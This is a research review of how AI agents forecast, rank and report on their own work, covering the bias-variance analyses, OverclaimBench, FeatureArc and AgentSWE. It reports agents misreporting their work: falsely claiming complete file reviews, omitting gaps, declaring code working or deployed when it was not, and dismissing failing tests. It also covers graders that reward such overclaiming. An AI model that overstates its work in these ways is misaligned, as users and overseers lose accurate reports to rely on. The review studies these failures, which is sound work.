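The direction of the error can change partly because a model's running time depends on its hardware. By Garikaparthi's figures, generating 200 tokens (word fragments) of code could take 4 seconds on a fast data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home computer. The model can't detect which machine it is running on, so it could give the same 10-second forecast on both, which would be too long for the chip and too short for the home computer.

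Looking back on finished work is easier than predicting it if the model has evidence. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko copied finished sessions and asked the agents how long they had worked. Agents with a clock were almost always right. Without one, they were typically off by only a few percentage points, because their transcripts were full of timestamps from files and test runs. When the researchers fed the transcripts to the models outside their usual software, the errors grew, and removing the timestamps doubled them.

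Garikaparthi's models had no timestamps, and GPT-4o's estimates of how long it had taken were wrong in both directions. It estimated 42 seconds for answers that had taken 8, and 30 seconds for agent tasks that had taken ten minutes. So an agent's estimate of the time it spent can be quite reliable or nearly worthless, depending on whether its record shows the time.

### Forecasts of the remaining budget

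An agent may also have to estimate whether it can finish with the resources it has left. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested five leading agents on this in four environments. The budget could cover the agent's own computation or the resources its actions used. At each step, the agent had to give lower and upper bounds on the budget it still needed, and raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish.

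The agents were consistently too optimistic. They kept using their budget on tasks that were unlikely to succeed when they should have warned the user early. Stronger agents were only somewhat more aware of their budget (the correlation with general ability was about 0.35).

This looks like the opposite of the results on duration, where the agents expected to need more time than they did, but both can be right. The forecasts that were 3.1 and 9.9 times too long came from successful runs, while the clearest failures in *BAGEN* came from tasks that the agents were probably never going to finish. An agent that assumes it will succeed will plan for what a successful run needs. That plan will be too low on a hopeless task, because no budget is large enough to finish it.

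The direction of the error can also depend on the units. An agent could estimate fairly accurately that it needs another 50,000 tokens but underestimate its writing speed by a factor of ten. Its forecast in minutes would then be about ten times too long. If it also overlooked a round of debugging, it would use more tokens than it forecast but still finish well ahead of schedule. Nobody has yet published forecasts of both tokens and time for the same runs, which would show how often this happens.

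## Experiments that repeat the same judgment

Researchers can separate run-to-run noise from persistent errors only by repeating a question, but most experiments so far have collected one self-assessment per task. Few published studies separate the two for stated probabilities. For example, Suvarna and colleagues asked five times but reported only the averages. There is more evidence from models that rate the same solutions repeatedly, agents that attempt the same repair repeatedly, and models that answer reworded versions of a question.

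### Models that rank their own solutions

In November 2026, Buvanesh and colleagues studied a common use of self-assessment, in which a model writes many solutions to a problem, scores them, and submits the one with the highest score. This works only if the model can recognise a correct solution among its own. They tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on competition mathematics, programming and puzzles, with 128 solutions per problem. The model rated each solution's correctness from 1 to 10. In SCORPIO, the method the researchers propose, the model rates solutions in random groups of four that change every round, and a solution's score is its average rating over the rounds.

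The researchers paired every wrong solution with every correct solution to the same problem. The model makes an error on a pair if the wrong solution scores at least as high as the correct one. If p is the probability of an error on a given pair, then

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A pair that the model always puts in the wrong order adds 1 to the squared bias and nothing to the variance. To estimate p, the researchers ran the whole scoring procedure 20 times. Chance variation in the estimate makes its square too high on average. To correct for this, they subtracted p(1 − p)/19 from the square, using the estimated p.

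Extra scoring rounds kept making the rankings more consistent, but the bias stopped improving. Between 10 and 20 rounds, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and the kind of problem. Buvanesh and colleagues fitted a curve to the variance and estimate from it that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the error with unlimited rounds.

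Repeating a judgment in the same way may not expose an error that a different procedure would catch. One mathematics problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfied certain equations. GPT-OSS-20B found the correct answer, 1/576, in 45 of its 128 solutions. In 67 others it answered 576, a mistake that comes from assuming that all three numbers are greater than 1. The model rated one of these wrong solutions 20 times on its own, without other solutions, and gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of those ratings. When it rated the same solution in groups of four, it gave it a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 ratings. In one group that the researchers describe, a correct solution led the model to notice the false assumption.

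### How to read the bias share

"Bias" here means persistent misranking, not optimism. If a model added two points to every score, no pair would change order, so this measure can't detect directional bias.

Even a judge with no leanings has some bias by this definition. If it decides every pair by tossing a coin, p is 0.5, and p² and p(1 − p) are both 0.25, so half of its error counts as bias. If a judge gives every solution a 10, all of its error counts as bias, because ties count as errors and p is therefore 1 for every pair. Both judges would nevertheless have an AUROC of 0.5.

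The bias share is the chance that a second run repeats an error made in the first. Over many pairs, it equals the average of p² divided by the average of p. For the coin, it is one half. If every pair were equally likely to be misranked, the share would equal the ranking error. Qwen3.5-4B's ranking error after 20 rounds was 0.17 in mathematics and 0.23 in programming, but its bias share was at least 66%, so its errors were heavily concentrated on particular pairs.

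The extrapolated figure of 91% to 99% is less informative, because averaging without limit pushes almost any judge towards 100%. Suppose the correct solution's ratings average one point higher than the wrong solution's on nine pairs in ten, and one point lower on the tenth. Suppose also that the difference between the two ratings in a single round is normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points.

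| Rounds averaged | Chance of error when the correct solution rates higher on average | Chance of error when it rates lower on average | Ranking error | Squared bias | Variance | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 81% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 100% |

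The squared bias falls at first because noise no longer reverses the nine pairs the judge gets right on average. It then settles near 0.10, the share of pairs the judge gets wrong on average. Buvanesh and colleagues give the same explanation for the early fall in their own data.

The variance share therefore depends on the number of rounds averaged, and the extrapolated figure doesn't measure how noisy a single judgment is. In the fitted curves, the variance after one round was about three to four times the variance after 20, so noise probably made up a much larger part of the error in a single round. More importantly, a substantial error remained after averaging many rounds. The accuracy of SCORPIO's choices levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 solutions was correct.

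These figures come from two small models and short, self-contained problems. Buvanesh and colleagues also tested a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on terminal tasks with eight attempts each. Its squared bias levelled off too, and its choices remained about 9 points below perfect selection. The plateau can therefore occur in larger models, though its share of the error could be quite different in them.

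It is less clear whether the result carries over to forecasts of success. Knowing how hard a problem is doesn't help a model rank solutions to that problem, but it helps a lot when the model has to predict which of a hundred different tasks it will fail.

The persistent errors depended partly on which model was judging. When Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B judged Qwen's solutions to the programming problems, their squared bias was almost the same (0.17 and 0.18), but they disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen's solutions more accurately than Qwen did, with a ranking error of 0.07 instead of 0.17 in mathematics and 0.13 instead of 0.23 in programming. It is also a more capable model, so its lower error doesn't show that Qwen favoured its own mistakes.

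### Noise in the work itself

Hägele and colleagues found in January 2026 that the longer a model reasons or acts, the more of its error comes from variance. This sounds like the opposite conclusion, but they measured errors in the work, which can be noisy even when the model's assessment of it is not.

On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers ran each model 30 times on each of 500 repairs and recorded which unit tests passed. Each test has a target of 1, for a pass. If a test fails with probability q, its squared bias is q² and its variance is q(1 − q), calculated as for the pairs of solutions. They call the variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It rose with the number of actions in all the models they tested, and with the length of reasoning on multiple-choice science questions.

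For a single test that a model fails with probability q, the variance share is q(1 − q)/q, or 1 − q. A model that fails the test 90% of the time has a variance share of 10%. If it improves and fails only 10% of the time, its variance share rises to 90%, although the variance is 0.09 in both cases. A higher share can therefore be a side effect of better work, and it doesn't mean the model has become more erratic in absolute terms.

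This objection doesn't refute the finding about length. Models reasoned longer on harder questions and got more of them wrong, so the formula alone would give a lower variance share on those questions, but the share was higher. Hägele and colleagues also split each task's runs at the median length, so both groups contained the same tasks. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the variance share was much higher among the longer runs. At the same average failure rate, a higher variance share means that fewer tests fail every time and more fail only sometimes.

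The split doesn't show that extra length causes the inconsistency. An agent may take more steps because it has already gone wrong, and the researchers did not investigate the cause.

The objection is stronger when applied to model size. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate, which by itself tends to raise the variance share. On easy questions the share fell with size anyway. On the hardest questions it tended to rise, though the trend was noisy, and some of that rise could come from the improvement in accuracy. (The researchers used a logarithmic measure of error on these questions, so 1 − q is only a rough guide there.)

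The test on science questions comes close to self-assessment, because Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini gave a probability for each of the four options. The variance therefore combines changes in their stated confidence with changes of answer, without separating the two.

### Agents that fail the same task every time

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench Verified repairs to look for tasks on which an agent submits a patch in all five runs and every patch fails. Mehta calls this a silent semantic failure. Each run ends normally with a plausible patch, so only the tests reveal the problem.

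| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs that solved the task | Tasks with five submissions and no success | Share of failed runs from those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

The "confident" in the title refers to submitting a patch. Mehta didn't ask the agents for probabilities, and because the task requires a patch, an agent may submit one it would rate as unlikely to be correct.

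GPT-5's results are detailed enough to estimate how much of its error is bias and how much is variance. It failed about 140 of its 250 runs, and 95 of those failures were on the 19 tasks it never solved. Depending on how the other failures were spread over the remaining 31 tasks, squared bias makes up between 73% and 91% of the error, after correcting for the small number of runs. If GPT-5 had failed every task at the same rate of 56%, squared bias would make up only 56% of the error. Rerunning a failed task would therefore usually have produced another failure.

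This is compatible with what Hägele and colleagues found about length, because GPT-5 took only about ten steps per run. Mehta also reports that silent failures were more common where runs were shorter, with a correlation of −0.26. That correlation pools all four models, and Gemini's runs averaged 78 steps, so it may reflect differences between models more than differences between short and long runs.

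Mehta argues that an agent fails repeatedly because it misreads the issue the same way each time and rebuilds the same wrong fix. As evidence, GPT-5's patches on these tasks shared 36% of their code tokens, compared with 5% for patches from unrelated tasks. But unrelated tasks are a weak baseline, since any two attempts at one bug are likely to edit the same files and use the same names. GPT-5's repeatedly failing patches scored 0.27 on textual similarity, while its patches for the same task averaged 0.29 over all tasks. If the two figures use the same measure, as they appear to, the failing patches were no more alike than usual. The repeated failures are well established, but the idea that each set comes from a single misreading has less support.

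Some of the persistence comes from the tasks. Seven tasks produced silent failures in at least three of the four models, while sixteen did so in only one. Asking the agent to explain the bug before editing hardly changed the success rate, which went from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5 and from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude.

In another test, Mehta applied the correct fix before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. The agents should have noticed that the bug was gone and submitted no changes. Every model edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its 50 runs, which shows a bias towards acting that recurs across tasks.

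### Why steady reports can accompany unsteady work

Suppose an agent fixes a certain bug in half of its attempts and predicts a 90% chance of success every time. Its results vary as much as pass-or-fail results can, but its forecasts have no run-to-run noise and are always 40 points too high. If the agent also declares the patch correct after every attempt, that report will be true half the time.

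An agent's results can also be consistent while its reports vary. An agent that always fails a task might forecast a 20% chance of success on one occasion and 80% on another. The variance in the work is separate from the variance in the reports, so measuring one gives little information about the other.

An agent's report can stay the same if it depends on things that don't change between attempts, such as the task description or the general look of a competent patch. A working patch may differ from a failing one by a single line. So even if long tasks make an agent's failures less predictable, as Hägele and colleagues found, its final messages could all remain optimistic.

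### Changing the wording

Rewording a question is different from repeating it, because the model gets a new prompt. If someone always uses the same prompt, any effect of its wording recurs and looks like bias. Several audits from 2026 measured the size of these effects.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, on factual questions. They worded the instruction to answer in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared each model's stated confidence across wordings that led to equivalent answers. On two of the question sets, SciQ and PopQA, the standard deviation of this confidence averaged only 1 to 2 percentage points.

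The stable confidence figures did not reflect good judgment. Xia and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question under one prompt and compared the model's confidence in them. Confidence differed only 3 to 7 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Since two conflicting answers usually can't both be right, the gap should have been much larger if the model could tell which was correct. Confidence was also often far from actual accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA.

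A simulation in the same work shows that standard scores can easily fail to detect this. The simulated judge used the difficulty of each question but ignored the answer it was meant to assess. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it could not tell which of two answers to the same question was better.

Larger changes to the format had much larger effects. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, October 2026) compared three ways for five small Qwen2.5 models to express confidence: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing earned nothing. The researchers had required a correlation of at least 0.60 between formats before treating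 them as measures of the same thing. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and the choice to pass, and 0.25 between labels and that choice.

Of the 15,000 numerical answers, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Under the scoring rule, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above two-thirds, but the models skipped 27% of the questions they had rated at least 90. So the level of the numbers was very steady, but their order did little to predict what the models would do in another format.

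The crowding near 100 explains some of the low correlations, since numbers that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. It doesn't explain the low correlation between labels and passing. Disagreement between formats is also weaker evidence of noise than a changed answer to an identical question, because a choice with a penalty for mistakes depends on how a model treats risk.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested whether models remain overconfident when they report their confidence on a different numerical scale. Their main audit covered five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten options, the models got 16% to 29% right, and their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. The main prompt asked for confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1. When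 a second prompt asked for a percentage, all five models were still overconfident, and the gap changed by less than 10 points for four of them. The questions were hard and the models small, so the size of the gap shouldn't be applied to current leading models.

The audit always used the model's most likely output, so it didn't measure run-to-run noise. It found that a prompt's wording can drastically change a model's accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B sorted 75% of news items correctly when the instruction was next to the answer slot, and 28% when the instruction came before the text. If its stated confidence had stayed the same, its overconfidence would have been 47 points higher with the second prompt.

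Another risk is that some replies contain no usable number. With one prompt, the researchers' software could read a confidence in only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on a sentiment test. An average over the readable replies could reflect only a small, unusual subset of the model's answers.

### Predictions measured against a noise ceiling

When a model seems to predict its own behaviour badly, part of the fault may lie in noisy measurements of that behaviour.

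Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, corrected for noise in the measured behaviour with a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given that noise. They calculated the ceiling by simulating repeated measurements, and dropped cases where noise made up more than half of the variation in the measured rates. If the ceiling is 0.80 and a model's predictions correlate at 0.24 with its measured behaviour, the predictions reach 30% of the ceiling.

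The study tested nine base models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations. For each evaluation, a model predicted how often it would do something under different conditions. In one, it predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, for each of several academic subjects. When the model was given only a description of the situation, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.19 when the model was given its own results under other conditions, and to 0.24 when it was given the exact test questions. The last method reached a median of 27% of the ceiling.

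Noise in the predictions could also have lowered the correlations, but the ceiling accounts only for noise in the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar compared two halves of the repeated predictions and found them consistent, so the models were mostly making the same poor predictions each time. The models made these predictions at temperature 0, which suppresses random variation, so predictions in ordinary use could be noisier.

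Most of the evaluations tested conduct such as lying under pressure or breaking a company's policy, and models understated their harmful behaviour. In the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, the rates they predicted from a description were 15 points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. That shift is consistently downward, whereas the low correlations come from models misjudging which conditions would produce the behaviour.

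One evaluation measured how accurately models answered questions in different academic subjects. When models saw the exact questions and predicted their own accuracy, their predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with their actual accuracy. The correlation was about the same (0.40) when they were asked to predict the accuracy of capable AI agents in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better predictor of a model's accuracy (0.62), and the other models' actual accuracy was better still (0.83). Models largely do badly on the same subjects, so little of the variation in a model's accuracy across subjects was specific to that model.

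The models also shared errors in level. In preliminary tests, their predictions of their own accuracy from a description were about 7 points too low on average. Replacing a model's prediction with the average of other models' predictions about themselves gave almost the same underestimate, 6 points.

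## What agents report about finished work

Four studies from September to November 2026 compared coding agents' final messages, or the test results behind those messages, with other evidence about the work. All four found frequent overstatement. But most of the studies had little or no way to record understatement, so their counts don't by themselves show that agents overstate their work more than they understate it.

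### Files that agents claimed to have read

In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues gave an agent a folder of files and asked for a short review. The five scenarios were a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a collection of mathematical proofs, and a software team's backlog. The folders held between 100 and 519 files, few enough for the models to read in full. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, and nothing in the prompt encouraged it to lie.

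The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. To measure coverage, the researchers used software to search each run's record for lines that occur in only one file. A file counted as opened if at least one of these lines had reached the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the final message and any saved report, and judged what the agent had claimed about its coverage.

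Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). They explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues classify both false claims and omissions as "misleading", a label that covers 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap | Misleading share |
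|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 80% |

Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 had almost the same share of misleading reports, but Fable 5's nearly always contained a false claim, while Grok's usually left out how it had scoped its review. An omission can mislead without a false statement, because someone who asked about the scope will probably take silence to mean that the agent read everything.

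The claims had little to do with how much the agents had read. Agents claimed a complete review about as often in runs where they had covered less than a tenth of the material as in runs where they had covered nearly all of it. Most of the explicit claims were false. Agents claimed to have opened every file 775 times but had done so in only 366 runs, so at most 47% of these claims were true.

Each folder also contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. Both groups missed more defects mostly because they hadn't read the evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read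 and 1.8% of the others. An admitted gap gives the user a reason to check the remaining files, but a false claim of completeness discourages checking.

In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent can start and direct. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600. The share of all reviews that were misleading fell from 46% to about 31%, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Users would therefore see fewer misleading reports overall, but an incomplete review would be less likely to come with a warning.

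### Reports from real development work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* studies ordinary use through SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from public repositories whose developers agreed to the logging. It uses two separate samples, one to estimate how often reports are wrong and one to identify the kinds of false claims agents make.

To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, the researchers picked 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They labelled a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

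A typical report makes several claims, so the share of claims that are unfaithful is lower. The researchers also built an automatic detector and tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. Its precision and recall imply that about 480 of those claims, or one in five, were unfaithful.

The sample for classifying false claims started from 1,221 annotations by Tang and colleagues, who had studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions. Smyth and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes in that study, rather than of all sessions or reports. A claim entered the new sample only if a user had challenged it and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. The researchers dropped 56 claims that they couldn't settle from the records and classified the remaining 339.

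| Kind of claim | Claims | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations, such as a wrong count or test result | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

(Some claims belong to more than one category.)

The 69.3% figure doesn't apply to the 435 random reports. Users challenge claims that cause them trouble, and "this is finished" causes trouble when the software then fails. They have less reason to object when the agent says a feature may not work and it turns out to work. The figure also leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors that the agent never conceded.

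Some of the errors don't make the agent or its work look better or worse. In one session, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. A count of unfaithful claims includes such slips as well as exaggerations, so 37.24% is not an overconfidence rate, even for the sessions in the random sample.

### False statements about actions and mistaken beliefs about quality

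An agent can misreport what it did, for example by claiming to have read a file it never opened, and checking the log is enough to expose this. It can also describe every action correctly but wrongly conclude that its code works, an error that usually takes a new test to expose.

OverclaimBench found that only 13 of the 339 challenged claims misreported whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. For example, one agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places on a web page, but in one of those places it had only imported the tooltip code without using it.

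Some of the overstated claims in that sample came alongside real edits and passing checks. In 56 of the overstated claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that something else worked. After a 19-millisecond test with a simulated client, one agent assured the user that a plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. In another session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version.

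The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In the runs where it did, the model restated the faulty step correctly, apparently without noticing the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line. A log of opened files would support that claim, because the model had the file open. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text, but they present this as an interpretation.

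A main agent that repeats a subagent's false claim may have no evidence that the claim is false. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Passing tests on code that fails

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to an agent's belief about its code. In October 2026, the study gave ten agents 73 tasks, each to build one software feature in 2 to 10 stages. The agent receives the requirements for one stage at a time, writes the code, and runs any tests it chooses. Hidden tests then check the new behaviour, but the agent never sees the results and builds the next stage on its own code, including any faults.

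Agents ended 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests. The hidden-test pass rate was 50.4% across all stages and 45.2% for stages that ended with a failing self-test.

If only a passing final self-test counts as a claim of success, the directional bias is 73.8 minus 50.4, or about +23 percentage points. The published rates also imply an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than chance. The agents differ widely, which the average does not show.

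| Agent | Stages ending with a passing self-test | Stages passing the hidden tests | Difference (points) | Hidden pass rate after a passing self-test | Hidden pass rate after a failing self-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.3% | 68.4% | +2 | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 77.9% | 56.3% | +22 | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 55.5% | +26 | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.3% | 49.4% | +48 | 49.6% | 20.0% (fewer than 20 stages) |
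| All ten agents | 73.8% | 50.4% | +23 | 52.7% | 45.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5's self-tests had almost no bias on average, but they were nearly useless for finding failed stages. Its code passed the hidden tests equally often whether its last self-test had passed or failed.

Misread requirements explain many of the false passes. Wang, Wu and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent failed the hidden tests even though it had inherited no failure from the previous stage, had tested every stated requirement and had seen its own tests pass. In just over half of them, the agent had written incorrect logic or misunderstood the specification. An agent that misunderstands a requirement can easily write a test with the same misunderstanding, and rerunning that test will not reveal the mistake. The hidden tests were reasonable. In a sample of 60 such stages, every expectation that the code first failed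 to meet was stated in the specifications or followed from them or from the original code.

Errors also persisted from one stage to the next. After a stage failed, agents never noticed the failure in 94.9% of cases. Of the 713 stages that followed a failure and still ended with a passing self-test, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

Unlike most of these studies, FeatureArc can record errors in both directions. Its published rates imply that about 920 stages had a passing self-test but failed the hidden tests, and about 170 had a failing self-test but passed them. However, a failing self-test doesn't mean the agent reported failure. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, agents dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present, and they had checked by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321. An agent might have accepted that its work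 was broken in at most the remaining 46 stages, so agents must have reported failure on work that passed the hidden tests in far fewer than 170 stages.

Agents were sometimes right to dismiss failures. Even if all 46 of the other stages passed the hidden tests, about 120 of the 321 dismissed failures must have come from stages whose new behaviour worked. Agents had reason to distrust their own tests, but they seldom checked whether that distrust was justified in a given case.

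### Agents that build other agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents' reports on larger pieces of work. The researchers asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers or one that repairs software. Each coding agent could try its product on a few example cases and see the scores. The researchers then ran the finished product on cases the coding agent had never seen.

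For the tasks of building an agent from scratch or tuning an existing one, the researchers compared 61 final reports with each agent's actions, files and feedback. They did not count a report as false solely because of a poor result on the unseen cases.

| Final report | Reports | Contradicted by the agent's own record |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admits partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

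If claims of completion and admissions of partial failure were equally reliable, the chance that all nine contradictions would fall among the claims of completion would be less than 2%. (This treats the reports as independent, although five models wrote all of them.) A reader could therefore trust an admission of partial failure more than a claim of completion.

None of the 21 admissions of failure was contradicted, but this is weak evidence that agents don't understate their work. Products built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the unseen cases, and 20 of the 50 scored zero. Agents had so little good work to understate that an admission of failure was almost certain to be right. The sample is also small enough that a true contradiction rate of up to about 13% is compatible with finding none.

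One of the nine contradicted reports both understated and overstated the agent's results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, though its log had scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks on which its product had become worse. A count that gives each report only one label would miss the understatement.

In four of the six contradicted reports on agents built from scratch, the builder claimed that code worked or that it had checked the code, when the final version had never run. In another, Qwen3.6 called its research agent complete and validated, although both example cases had scored 5 out of 100 in the previous round. These errors are more serious than overrating an untested program, because the builder already had the evidence against its claim.

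An accurate report can also mislead. In eleven runs, the last score on the example cases was at least 90, but the products averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. An agent that accurately reported its score on the examples would have led the user to expect a much better product.

### Completion claims in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model around its release. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic.

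Such rates depend heavily on the test. The firm Digital Applied (2026) reviewed the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and gives the model's rate of dishonest code summaries as 4.6%, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all its runs and 74% of the runs where the review was incomplete. These results can both be right, since summarising code and reviewing hundreds of files offer different opportunities to overclaim. But the low rate for code summaries does not show how honestly the model reports on a long, tedious job.

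Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the company's best result so far on its automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. The company has also broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks and impossible ones. Because the audit covers many kinds of conduct, its result isn't a rate of false completion claims. In FeatureArc, Opus 5.5 failed to notice its earlier failures in 95.2% of the stages that followed one, and GPT-6 Astra in 95.6%. The audit wouldn't necessarily catch such errors, because an agent that hasn't noticed a fault can sincerely report that its work is sound.

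Some evidence suggests that training pushes agents towards overclaiming. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. A report that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to be complete if the grader reads only the report. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. There was no version trained the old way to compare them with, so this figure doesn't show how much the change helped.

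### What a symmetric count would need

Let s be the share of jobs that an agent really finishes, a the share of unfinished jobs that it reports as finished, and b the share of finished jobs that it reports as unfinished. If a report of "finished" counts as 1 and anything else as 0, then

directional bias = (1 − s) × a − s × b

A study that looks only for overclaims measures a, the share of unfinished runs that agents report as finished, but not b, the share of finished runs that they report as unfinished. In OverclaimBench, agents finished 32.1% of runs (s) and explicitly made false claims in 52.8% of the rest (a). The directional bias, (1 − s)a − sb, is therefore 35.9 − 32.1b percentage points. Smyth and colleagues put every run in which the agent opened all the files into one category, whatever the agent claimed, so b could be anything from 0 to 1.

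Even if b were 1, the bias would be +4 points, so the pooled results overstate the work done on these five scenarios. The bias could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points, but it is probably near the top of that range because there is little reason to think that agents often deny having read files they did read. The counts are enough to show the direction of the bias for five of the twelve models. The other seven would have to deny between 44% (Grok-4.6) and 98% (Qwen3.8-27B) of their complete reviews to cancel out their false claims.

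The result might not carry over to easier work. Smyth and colleagues chose large folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus. Suppose an agent finished 90% of its jobs and still reported 52.8% of its unfinished jobs as finished. Its bias would be 5.3 − 90b points, where b is the share of finished jobs it undersells, so underselling only 6% of them would bring the bias to zero. Bias in elicited probabilities and self-scores also depends on difficulty in this way.

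To measure bias rather than overclaiming alone, a study would need to include plenty of successful work and check the reports on it as closely as the reports on failures. It would count "I haven't tested this" as an error if the agent had run the test, and treat an unmentioned success the same way as an unmentioned gap. It would also need to sample reports at random rather than start from complaints. Repeating each job, as OverclaimBench did, would help distinguish a consistent habit from variation between runs. Opus 5, for example, claimed a complete review in 36 of its incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in 25, but those pooled figures mix differences between scenarios with differences between repeats.

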